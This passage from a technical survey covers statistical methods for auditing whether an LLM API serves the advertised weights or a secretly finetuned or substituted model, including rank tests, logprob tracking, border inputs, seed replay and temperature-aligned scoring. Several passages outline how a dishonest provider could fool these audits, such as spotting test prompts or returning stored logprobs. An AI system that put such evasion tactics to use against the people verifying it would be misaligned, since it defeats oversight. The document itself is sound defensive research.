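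Perfect cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation is quite plausible because training makes the original's first choice more probable in some contexts and less probable in others. The kernel test avoids this problem by squaring the differences for each prompt before adding them up, so opposite shifts can't cancel. It needs several responses per prompt to detect these shifts, which reduces its power in the finetuning experiment.

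### The assumption behind the power theory

Alongside the experiments, Zhu and colleagues derive how the number of queries should grow as a change becomes harder to detect. They assume that the token with rank $k$ always has the probability

$$p(k)=\frac{k^{-s}}{\zeta(s)},\qquad s>1$$

where $\zeta(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The larger $s$ is, the more the first choice dominates. It has 38% of the probability at $s=1.5$ and 83% at $s=3$.

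Their justification is Zipf's law, which describes how often words occur in a large collection of text. A model's prediction for a single next token need not follow the same pattern. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, examined such predictions in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. They found that the 2,000 highest logits at each position fall along a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank. Softmax turns such a line into the power law that the theory assumes, with $s$ between about 1.4 and 1.7.

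The assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation, at least for models that have only been pretrained. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 doubles the exponent, to roughly 2.8 to 3.4. But the ten highest-ranked tokens hold most of the probability and are only ten of the 2,000 points on the line, so a line that fits the other 1,990 well could still fit poorly for the tokens the model usually writes. Instruction tuning may also change the exponent, since it usually concentrates the distribution.

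The theory covers two simple changes. In the first, $s$ shifts by a small amount $\epsilon$ and the order of the tokens stays the same. Detecting this shift takes a number of queries that grows as $(s-1)^2/\epsilon^2$ when $s$ is close to 1 and as $s^5/\epsilon^2$ when $s$ is large. In the second, a randomly drawn token swaps places with the first choice. Detecting this swap takes a fixed number of queries when $s$ is close to 1 and a number proportional to $2^s$ when $s$ is large, because the original then puts nearly all its probability on one token, so the drawn token is usually the first choice already and the swap changes nothing.

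An auditor cannot use either result to work out how many queries to send, because the formulas leave out the constants and describe the rank of one token instead of an average over 30. The second result also has an error. The number of queries should depend on the Cramér-von Mises distance between the percentile distribution and a uniform one. That distance cannot exceed $1/3$, but Zhu and colleagues use a quantity in its place that approaches 1 as $s$ approaches 1. The evidence for the test's power therefore comes from the experiments.

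### What the auditor needs and what the provider might do

The test requires a local copy of the original model, so it works only when the developer has published the weights, as Fang and colleagues point out. Zhu and colleagues could run models of up to 11 billion parameters on one graphics card, but generating 10,000 reference responses from a much larger model would need more hardware. The local copy also has to use the same settings as the service. When *API-TAIL* recalibrated the test to tolerate a range of settings an honest provider might use, the test lost all power against the 10% substitutions it tried.

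Much of the test is designed to keep a dishonest provider from noticing the audit. Each prompt comes from a real conversation and goes to the service only once, so the provider sees no repeated or strange requests. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether this works. They mention that a provider might still spot an audit from connections between the prompts, and since WildChat is public, a provider could also recognise its prompts.

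The experiments also did not include a provider who knows how the test works. Such a provider also has the original's weights and can calculate the average log-rank of a response before sending it. For each request, the provider could generate several responses from the finetuned model, pick a percentile at random, and send the response closest to it. The percentiles would then look nearly uniform. This would multiply the cost of serving each request, which makes little sense for a provider trying to save money, but a provider who wanted to change the model's behaviour secretly might accept the expense. The auditor could make this harder by choosing the score at random from a long list after collecting the responses, since the provider would then have to match the original on every score on the list.

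## Detecting change from a single output token

The kernel and rank tests compare responses of 30 or 50 tokens. But finetuning shifts probabilities most near the start of a response, so the first token alone may hold much of the evidence. Researchers in France have developed two methods that use only this token. One requires the service to return log probabilities, while the other works from text alone.

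### Averaging log probabilities

An auditor who sees only sampled tokens needs hundreds of them to estimate one probability. A service that returns logprobs gives the probability directly. If the service did the arithmetic identically every time, any difference between the logprobs from two requests with the same prompt would prove that something had changed. In practice the logprobs fluctuate, mainly because the service processes each request alongside others and uses different machines. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and saw each token's logprob vary around a steady average.

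Their 2025 method, *logprob tracking*, compares these averages. The auditor sends "x", requests one token of output, and records the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The auditor does this ten times at the start and ten times later. Let $V$ be the set of all tokens that appear in any of the 20 lists, and let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ be the average logprobs of token $i$ in the earlier and later requests. The statistic is the mean absolute difference:

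$$S=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If a token is missing from one of the lists, the auditor uses the lowest logprob in that list, since the token's true logprob can't be higher. A permutation test on the 20 requests then gives the p-value, as in the kernel test.

Suppose the lists contain three tokens, with these averages:

| Token | Earlier | Later | Absolute difference |
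|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.53 | 0.03 |
| B | −1.20 | −1.14 | 0.06 |
| C | −3.00 | −3.09 | 0.09 |

Here $S$ is 0.06. If single logprobs fluctuate by about 0.02, an average of ten is off by about 0.006, so 20 requests are enough to detect the change. The probability of token A fell from 60.7% to 58.9%. An auditor who could only count how often the service returned A would need about 5,800 answers to detect this drop.

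The logarithm also makes the test sensitive to rare tokens. If a token's probability doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, its logprob rises by 0.69, as much as if it had doubled from 10% to 20%. The Hamming kernel would barely register the first change.

Logprobs could also make it harder to hide a finetuned model by sending it only some of the requests. If a tenth of requests go to the finetuned copy, $S$ shrinks to about a tenth of its size. But each request returns the logprobs of whichever model answered it, so the values would fall into two groups. An auditor who looked at them one by one could notice the second group after a few dozen requests if the shift was larger than the noise. Chauvin and colleagues did not test mixed traffic, so this is a prediction.

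### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It produces 58 modified copies of a model, some almost identical to the original and others badly damaged. The researchers applied it to five instruction-tuned models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 copies.

Twenty of the 58 copies are finetuned, half with full finetuning and half with LoRA. The training runs last 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, with one example per step and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The examples are single-turn conversations with GPT-4 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats between users and various models. Chauvin and colleagues chose this data to make detection difficult, because the original models already answer in much the same way. The other 38 copies have either some weights set to zero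 or random noise added to all weights.

They compared logprob tracking with the kernel test and with a small benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. To create realistic noise, they processed the test prompts in batches with random chat traffic. Each comparison used ten outputs per prompt from each model.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
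| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Kernel test | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so a comparison of ten requests with ten others covers 20 hours. Logprob tracking is clearly better than the kernel test. Its lead over the algebra questions is less certain, since the intervals overlap, but it costs about 2,000 times less.

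These AUCs are averages over all 58 kinds of copy, about two-thirds of which don't involve finetuning, so they don't measure how well each method detects instruction finetuning. Chauvin and colleagues plot the finetuning results separately. Logprob tracking could detect full finetuning after a single step, but all three methods performed poorly on LoRA.

An AUC also doesn't measure how often the test would flag a modified model at a fixed false-alarm rate. An auditor who tests every hour needs a very low false-alarm rate, and at that rate a method with an AUC of 0.915 may detect modified models much less often than the AUC suggests.

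The choice of prompt made little difference. Among 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, the longest had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than "x". This is further evidence that finetuning affects outputs on unrelated prompts, since "x" has only the chat template in common with the training conversations.

### Why LoRA was harder to detect

Chauvin and colleagues measured the L2 distance between the original and finetuned weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for each kind of training.

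| Steps | LoRA | Full finetuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.3\times10^{-9}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | about 3,000 |
| 16 | $9.5\times10^{-8}$ | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ | about 1,400 |
| 256 | $1.4\times10^{-5}$ | $3.5\times10^{-3}$ | 250 |

After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the weights about as far as full finetuning did in one step. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's low rank, which was 8 here. They treat the LoRA update as an approximation of the full update that keeps only its eight largest components, which always makes it smaller than the original.

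This explanation accounts for only a small part of the gap. The largest attention matrices in this model are 896 by 896, so a full update to one has at most 896 components. The eight largest components hold at least 8/896 of the squared length, so the approximation is at least about a tenth as long as the full update. LoRA also left the layers outside attention unchanged, but that probably doesn't raise the ratio to 3,000.

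The learning rate is a more likely cause. LoRA adds the product $BA$ to a weight matrix, and $B$ starts at zero. With the usual optimizers, the first step changes each entry of $B$ by about the learning rate. Multiplying by the small random numbers in $A$ makes the change to the weights much smaller than that, whereas full finetuning changes the weights themselves by about the learning rate. Rounding may have widened this gap. TinyChange stores weights in a 16-bit format in which a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so a much smaller update would disappear if it were added to the stored weight.

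Developers normally compensate by training LoRA at a higher learning rate. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning. At its best rate, LoRA learned small and medium-sized instruction datasets as well as full finetuning did. It did worse when restricted, as in TinyChange, to the attention layers. The company's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep the full-finetuning rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA.

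Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, 100 times that in TinyChange, and a scaling parameter twice as large. According to Thinking Machines, the size of the first LoRA updates is proportional to the product of these two settings and the initial size of $A$. If $A$ started at the same size, their early updates were each about 200 times as large as in TinyChange. That would explain why the rank test could detect LoRA training from text alone within about 16 updates, while logprob tracking had trouble with LoRA in TinyChange.

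Finished LoRA adapters can also measurably shift the next-token distribution. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) compared models with and without their adapters on ten short prompts. One adapter, made for a different version of Llama, shifted the distribution by an average KL of 0.10, in the same range as the legitimate adapters. By comparison, raising the probability of "yes" from 60% to 70% gives a KL of only about 0.02. LoRA finetuning is therefore hard to detect mainly when it has hardly changed the model.

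### Prompts where two tokens tie

Most services don't return logprobs. For these, Chauvin and colleagues developed a second method, B3IT, in 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's most likely first output tokens are tied or nearly tied. At a very low temperature, even a tiny change in the model can break the tie and completely change the answers.

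The table shows the probability of the leading token when there are two possible tokens and finetuning widens the gap between their logits by 0.02.

| Temperature | Tokens tied before | Gap of 1 before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 73.1% → 73.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55.0% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Lowering the temperature $T$ amplifies any change in the logits by $1/T$, but it also concentrates the probability on the leading token. If the top two logits differ by $\Delta > 0$, the probability of any other token falls roughly as $e^{-\Delta/T}$. This probability shrinks faster than any power of $1/T$ grows, so the change becomes undetectable. If the top two tokens are tied, $\Delta$ is zero, the probability stays split between them, and the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. Chauvin and colleagues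 call this sharp difference between the two cases a phase transition.

Two logits often tie exactly because computers round them, though they almost never would without rounding. In a common 16-bit format, logits between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125, so two nearby values can easily become equal. Numerical noise, which varies between requests, then determines which token ranks first. If a service's calculations never varied, it would give the same answer every time at temperature 0, even for a tie, and the method would find no border inputs.

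To find border inputs, the auditor sends many different one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows. Any prompt that gets more than one answer counts as a border input. If two tokens are perfectly tied, three requests produce both of them 75% of the time, and two requests only 50%. If a fraction $f$ of prompts are such border inputs and the auditor moves to the next prompt as soon as two answers differ, the expected number of requests needed to find one is $4/f$ with up to two requests per prompt and $4/f-2/3$ with up to three. Allowing a fourth lowers the expected total further only if more than 75% of prompts are border inputs.

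Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints covering 78 models. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with up to 1,000 prompts, and on 76% with 2,000 prompts. They left out free and expensive endpoints, so the share may differ for the most advanced models. An earlier search with 5,000 prompts turned up 26 border inputs for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the model in the running example, as served by Together AI.

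### Comparing the answers before and after

The auditor next collects 50 answers to each border input as a reference, then returns later for a few more. The simplest test compares the *supports*, the sets of tokens that appear in each collection, and flags the service if any token appears in only one of them. For a tie between $k$ tokens, with $n_1$ earlier answers and $n_2$ later ones, the false-alarm rate is at most

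$$k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

This test almost never misses a complete collapse. If finetuning breaks a two-way tie, the later answers are all the same token, and the test misses the change only if all 50 earlier answers were that token too.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If two tokens are tied and the auditor collects three later answers per input, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same token all three times, which causes a false alarm. Across five border inputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%. The auditor would need eight later answers per input to bring this below 5%.

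Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a more gradual measure in their experiments, the total variation distance between the earlier and later answers, averaged over five prompts. Three identical answers to a perfectly tied prompt give a distance of 0.5, while two of one token and one of the other give about 0.17. An unchanged model gives three identical answers on all five prompts in about one in a thousand tests, and on at least four of them in 1.6% of tests. An auditor who flagged the service when at least four prompts each gave three identical answers would need 15 short requests per test and would have few false alarms.

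The tests of the border-input method used an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. After one step of full finetuning, the AUC was 0.87. The average AUC over all models and kinds of change was 0.9, with hourly monitoring costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the kernel test at temperature 0 reached 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The border-input method came close to logprob tracking without using logprobs.

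Using several prompts helps more than repeating one. Sampling ten answers from each of five border inputs worked better than sampling 50 from one, probably because a given change may leave some ties in place.

The auditor has to search for new ties after each detected change, since the old ones are likely to be gone. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this by using the same natural-language prompts for every endpoint. The monitor accumulates evidence with e-values, statistics that let the auditor check the result at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

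### Limits on what the auditor can see

Both methods depend on features that a service can withhold. A service can leave out logprobs or refuse requests for just one output token. Chauvin and colleagues found that on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At the prices above, this would raise the cost of hourly logprob tracking from $0.14 to only about $1.70 a year.

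Models that reason before they answer are harder to test because their first token belongs to the reasoning, which a service may hide. Two of the 131 endpoints in the border-input study, both on Amazon Bedrock, hid it and could not be tested. On some others, Chauvin and colleagues had to pay for hundreds of reasoning tokens to get any output. Counting the border inputs found this way raised the share of usable endpoints only from 76% to 78%.

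A dishonest provider could also recognise the test, since few users send a lone "x" every hour. It could then answer one-letter prompts with stored logprobs from the original model. The auditor can use longer prompts instead, which work just as well but cost more. The search for border inputs is even easier to spot because it requires sending thousands of one-token prompts, three times each, at temperature 0.

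### A changed endpoint and a wrong model

Chauvin and colleagues use logprob tracking and border inputs to test whether an endpoint has changed since an earlier date. The running example instead requires testing whether the endpoint matches the published weights of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Monitoring for changes cannot detect finetuning that the provider did before monitoring began, however sensitive the method is.

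An alarm can also mislead the auditor, because the monitor will flag a change even when the provider replaces the finetuned copy with the original model it claimed to be serving. Without trusted weights or another trusted source of outputs, the auditor can't tell which of the two versions was the original.

An auditor with a local copy could run logprob tracking on the service and the copy at the same time. The copy would need the same chat template as the service, and differences in hardware and software would add to $S$ even if the weights were identical. TinyChange does not measure this effect because all its outputs came from the same software and type of graphics card.

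Border inputs are less suited to such a comparison because they depend partly on the machine. Chauvin and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints serving the same model through different providers. The odds that a prompt was a border input on one endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was a border input on the other. For endpoints serving different models, the odds were 1.07 times as high. Border inputs therefore carry over between providers to some extent, but one that exists on the local copy and not on the service would be weak evidence of finetuning.

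For closed models, an auditor can use the developer's API as the reference instead of local weights. Miao and colleagues compare a suspect service's answers with stored answers from the official one, using five short multiple-choice prompts and 250 requests in all. Each audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. They compute a p-value for each prompt and combine the five in a way that gives most weight to the smallest, so a change that affects only one prompt can still be detected. The method detected most substitutions among 16 different models, but they did not test it on a finetuned copy of the claimed model.

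### Replaying the random choices

A service picks its tokens partly at random, so a single answer is poor evidence. If the auditor knew the outcomes of the random draws, a single unexpected token could be revealing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called Token-DiFR, which compares a service's tokens with those that trusted weights would produce.

Many services sample by adding random noise to the logits. For each token $i$, the program draws a number $g_i$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and chooses the token with the largest value of

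$$z_i=\ell_i+T\,g_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the token's logit. This gives every token exactly its softmax probability at temperature $T$. The numbers $g_i$ come from a random number generator that starts from a *seed*. An auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them, compute the logits with the original weights, and work out which token the original would have chosen. If that token is $\hat t$ and the service returned $t^*$, the score is

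$$\min\big(z_{\hat t}-z_{t^*},\ \Delta_{\max}\big)$$

The score is zero if the tokens match. Otherwise it measures how far the returned token fell short, capped at $\Delta_{\max}$ so that outliers don't dominate the average.

For example, suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 under the original model, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of −0.3 and 0.4. Adding the noise to the logits gives totals of 1.7 and 1.4, so the original model would choose the first token. If finetuning has raised the second logit to 1.5, its total becomes 1.9 and the service returns the second token. The auditor records a score of 0.3 (1.7 − 1.4), although the second token was a plausible answer.

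Knowing the seed can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In the yes-or-no example, finetuning raises the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.70. With the same noise, the two models give different answers 10% of the time, so 16 answers have a better than 80% chance of including a mismatch. Without the seed, the auditor needs 181 answers. If only a tenth of requests go to the finetuned model, the auditor needs about 160 answers with the seed and 18,800 without it, because the required number grows as $1/\epsilon$ when the seed is known and as $1/\epsilon^2$ otherwise.

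These figures are based on the assumption that an honest service always reproduces the auditor's tokens. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched, and the rest differed because of numerical noise. The auditor therefore has to average scores over many tokens and compare the average with one from trusted machines. With 300 tokens, the method detected 4-bit storage of the weights with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

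Token-DiFR needs only one pass of the original model over each response, while the rank test needs 100 reference responses per prompt. A provider can try to hide the change by adjusting the modified model's temperature until its responses have the expected average log probability under the original model. In the experiments, this defeated a test based on that average, but Token-DiFR still detected the modified models.

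Karvonen and colleagues tested quantization, wrong seeds, wrong temperatures and sampling errors, but not finetuning. The method should also work for finetuning, since it responds to any change in the logits that alters a token. In a rank analysis, Zhang, Liao and colleagues found that already tuned models, after further supervised training, produced tokens that were not the original's first choice at about 21% of positions. That is far above the mismatch rate of an honest service, but the training used about 114,000 examples, and training on 500 examples would probably cause far fewer mismatches.

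The auditor also needs a service that accepts a seed and uses a known sampling procedure. Neither is needed at temperature 0, because the noise term disappears and the original model always chooses its most likely token. Anyone with the published weights can run this check today. But a provider could send requests at temperature 0 to the original and all others to the finetuned copy, so auditing ordinary traffic still requires the provider to accept seeds. Differences in the chat template will also raise the score, even without finetuning, as Karvonen and colleagues found with some providers of Llama 3.1 8B.

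## Differences that honest serving produces

A provider can run exactly the weights it advertises and still fail an equality test. The test compares responses, which also depend on the serving software, the hardware, the sampling settings and any text the provider adds to the prompt. Providers document little of this. An auditor needs to know how much these factors can change the responses, because a short finetune on 500 records may well change them less.

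### Arithmetic that changes with the load

Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect its value. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 if the computer adds from left to right, and 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A language model adds up thousands of products for each logit, and the software may choose the order according to how many requests it is processing together. Willison (2025) quotes a paper in which Thinking Machines identifies this as the main reason identical requests to a service give different results. The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the service is, which no single user can see or control. Different graphics cards and number formats also change the rounding.

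The errors are usually tiny. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on five popular serving programs and on a reference library, with the same weights, prompts, temperature and graphics card. With most of the programs, the logprob of the top token typically differed from the reference by less than 0.01, or about 1% of the token's probability. At temperature 0, even a difference this small can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the response may then be completely different. At higher temperatures, the randomness of sampling hides most of the difference.

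When Zhu and colleagues changed the graphics card, models other than Mistral also set off false alarms. The rank test flagged Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in 9.4% of audits and Gemma-2-9B-it in 6.0%, while the kernel test flagged them in 14.2% and 8.4%. An auditor who relied on the nominal 5% false alarm rate could therefore accuse an honest provider almost three times as often as intended.

### Settings and hidden text

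Default settings can change a model's scores far more than rounding does. In experiments by Pape and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when run with the reference library and 61.9% when run with the program Ollama. Most of the gap came from two defaults. Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, and turning it off by setting it to 1.0 raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra token to the start of the prompt, even when configured to use the prompt as given, and removing that token raised the score by 7.4 points. Differences in arithmetic changed scores by at most a few points, in either direction.

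A repetition penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the text. The usual version divides a positive logit by the penalty, so a penalty of 1.1 lowers a logit of 11 to 10 and cuts the token's odds by a factor of 2.7. A presence penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token already used, and a penalty of 1.5 cuts each one's odds by a factor of 4.5.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. With a top-p setting of 0.8, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.8. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, it keeps the first two, rescales their probabilities to 0.74 and 0.26, and removes the third. Temperature changes the probabilities without removing any tokens. Both can make responses more uniform, as instruction finetuning often does.

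A default system prompt may be the hardest setting to allow for, because it can contain anything. Miao and colleagues checked their multiple-choice test against 26 changes to one or more settings, keeping the model the same and comparing its answers with a stored reference that had no system prompt. Under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, the test flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 31% of audits, but some of these changes caused frequent false alarms for the other three models. The test flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time when the model was asked for direct answers, lowercase text or another fixed style. The effect was hard to predict from the size of the change, since some drastic changes always triggered the test for one model and never for another.

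Researchers disagree about whether these alarms are mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that their rank test detects a wrong temperature or top-p setting better than the kernel test does, and they consider this an advantage because a user who requests a temperature ought to get it. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change in outputs, whatever its origin, because such changes can prevent others from reproducing a result. Both positions make sense for an auditor checking whether a service behaves as advertised, but an alarm caused by a temperature setting is a false alarm for an auditor checking whether someone has finetuned the model.

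### A missing space

A one-character difference is the smallest known cause of a failed audit. Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the model in the running example, on Hugging Face's inference service. The kernel test rejected equality in every simulated audit, while the rank test rejected it in 18.8% of them.

The service left out the space at the start of the reference responses. The kernel test compared responses character by character, so the missing space moved every character after it one place to the left. If the reference begins " The total" and the service returns "The total", none of the nine characters returned matches the reference character in the same position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the kernel test's rejection rate fell to 0.211, close to the rank test's.

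An auditor can avoid this error by removing leading spaces from every response before the comparison. If one test gives a strong result and another a weak one, that is also a reason to read some of the responses before accusing anyone.

### The original under any legitimate configuration

The null hypothesis so far has compared the audited model with the original at one known setting. A fairer hypothesis is that the service runs the original under some configuration that an honest provider might use. If $C$ is the set of such configurations and $P_c$ the original's output distribution under configuration $c$, this *composite null* is

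$$H_0:\ \text{for some } c\in C,\quad P_{\text{audited}}(\cdot\mid x)=P_c(\cdot\mid x)\ \text{ for every prompt } x$$

Gao and colleagues used a two-member version of it in their audit of Llama services. They accepted weights stored in either 32 or 16 bits, ran one test against each, and flagged a service only if both tests rejected. This controls the false-alarm rate because, if a service honestly uses 16 bits, the 16-bit test rejects at most 1% of the time, the rate they had set, and the two tests cannot both reject more often than that. Requiring both rejections also limits power, since the rule cannot detect a modified model more often than the weaker test does.

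An auditor can also calibrate a single statistic to the worst configuration. For each configuration in $C$, they run the original and find the value that the statistic exceeds in 5% of audits, then use the largest of these values as the threshold. An honest service is then flagged at most 5% of the time under any configuration in $C$, but it may be flagged more often under a configuration the auditor left out.

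Allowing for differences in honest serving can greatly reduce a test's power. In the yes-or-no example, 181 answers at temperature 1 are enough to detect a rise from 60% to 70% with 80% power. But an honest provider might also use a temperature of 0.5, at which the original model would answer "yes" 69% of the time, and the test would flag that provider in about 73% of audits. To reduce this to 5%, the auditor must raise the threshold from 67% to about 75% "yes" answers, which lowers the power against the finetuned model from 80% to about 8%. Restoring 80% power takes about 22,000 answers. If finetuning had raised the rate only to 65%, some honest temperature between 0.5 and 1 would produce the same rate, and no number of answers to this prompt could distinguish finetuning from a change in temperature.

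Using more prompts can help an auditor distinguish a change of temperature from finetuning. A change of temperature divides every difference between logits by the same number on every prompt, whereas finetuning widens some differences and narrows others. The auditor can therefore estimate the temperature from all the responses together and look for differences that it doesn't explain.

### API-TAIL

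*API-TAIL*, which the company TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, takes this approach. The auditor sends 200 different prompts, collects one response to each, and runs the original model over the returned text. For the token at position $t$, the surprisal $s_t$ is minus its log probability under the original at temperature $T$. If the original had written the text at that temperature, the average surprisal at that position would be the entropy $H_t$, with some variance $\sigma_t^2$. The score of a response with $L$ tokens is

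$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

It measures how much more surprising the response is than the original's own responses would be, in standard deviations. Suppose a response has 30 tokens and the original's probabilities at every position are again 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The original would choose the least likely token 1.5 times on average. A response that contains the most likely token 21 times, the second most likely 7 times and the least likely twice scores 0.2. A response with counts of 16, 8 and 6 scores 3.3.

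The next step is the *temperature alignment*. If the service samples at a higher temperature than the auditor assumes, nearly all its responses look too surprising, and if it samples at a lower one, they look too predictable. The auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the value $\hat T$ at which the scores add up as nearly as possible to zero:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\Big|\sum_{r=1}^{N}z_r(T)\Big|$$

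Finally, the auditor counts the responses that still score above 3. An honest setting should shift the whole batch, and the alignment removes most of that shift. A different model that answers a tenth of the requests should leave about twenty responses that look odd at any temperature. The threshold, between 5 and 8 responses out of 200, comes from the worst of 16 to 19 configurations, which include several temperatures, truncation settings, penalties, number formats and a default system prompt.

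The company tested the method on services that offer Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it through OpenRouter. It treated the 26 endpoints it found with ordinary settings, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma, as honest. The table gives the highest false-alarm rate among them and the method's power when the main substitute answers 10% of requests.

| Claimed model | Length and settings | Highest false-alarm rate | API-TAIL's power | Kernel and rank tests' power |
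|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 30 tokens, temperature 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Qwen | Up to 400 tokens, provider's defaults | 0.002 | 0.69 | Not tested |
| Gemma | 30 tokens, temperature 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Gemma | Up to 400 tokens, provider's defaults | 0.069 | 1.00 | Not tested |

Across the 16 combinations of substitute and setting, API-TAIL's power had a median of 0.99 and was at least 0.69 in 13. The kernel and rank tests, using the same set of configurations and the same worst-case rule, detected nothing. Giving the kernel test ten responses per prompt, as Gao and colleagues had recommended, did not help in a separate check on Qwen.

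Much of API-TAIL's advantage comes from the alignment. With the temperature fixed at 1, its power fell to zero in three of the four rows. The list of configurations also matters. The company had found in an earlier study that Qwen's developer applies a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own service. When the list included no penalties, the test wrongly flagged that service as a fake version of Qwen in 26.9% of audits of short responses.

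The company judged the 26 endpoints honest from their documentation and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody inspected their weights, so a pass shows only that the test agrees with the documentation. The comparison also covers more configurations than some audits need, since it includes temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 even for endpoints that had just passed the temperature check. An auditor who has done that check could leave those temperatures out, and the kernel and rank tests would probably recover some of their power. Dropping default system prompts would be riskier, because API-TAIL flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits of short responses and 99% of audits of long ones.

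### Why a light finetune might pass

These experiments substituted only other models, not finetuned copies of the claimed one, so they don't directly test the running example.

API-TAIL may miss light instruction finetuning, though no published experiment has tested this. Such finetuning probably makes every response slightly unusual and few responses very unusual, and API-TAIL's alignment is designed to remove small shifts that affect the whole batch.

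Suppose the provider serves the finetuned copy to everyone, and this raises the average score from 0 to 0.3 without changing the spread. The average of 200 scores has a standard error of about 0.07, so an auditor who knew the provider's settings would see a shift of more than four standard errors. The alignment cancels this shift with a slightly higher temperature. Even without the alignment, counting extreme scores would not reveal the shift. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected number above 3 in 200 rises only from 0.3 to 0.7, far below the threshold.

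API-TAIL failed to detect the older Qwen release on its developer's platform, which fits this concern. With long responses, the test's power was only 0.07 even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. A heavier finetune would be easier to detect if it made the model write whole responses that the original would hardly ever produce.

The fitted temperature might preserve some of the lost evidence. When an older Qwen release answered 10% of the short requests, the average fitted value rose from 0.498 to 0.567, although the auditor had requested 0.5. If a service is known to obey the temperature setting, a fitted value clearly different from the requested one would be worth investigating. The difference would not prove finetuning, because penalties and system prompts can also change the fitted value.

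### Audits of live services

Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its responses also looked less varied than the original's, which could come from a lower temperature, truncation or further training, but the researchers could not tell which. Only two providers had disclosed any optimization that alters the output, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test although it said it quantized its models.

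Zhu and colleagues later ran their rank test on a few endpoints. It rejected equality in more than 96% of simulated audits for Llama-3.2-3B at two providers, Nebius and Novita, and in 31% for Gemma-2-9B at Nebius. The researchers did not establish the cause either.

Monitoring over time has produced more alarms. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months with logprob tracking. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 0.9 per endpoint per year, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier alarms, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. In at least one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a minor change to the tokenizer.

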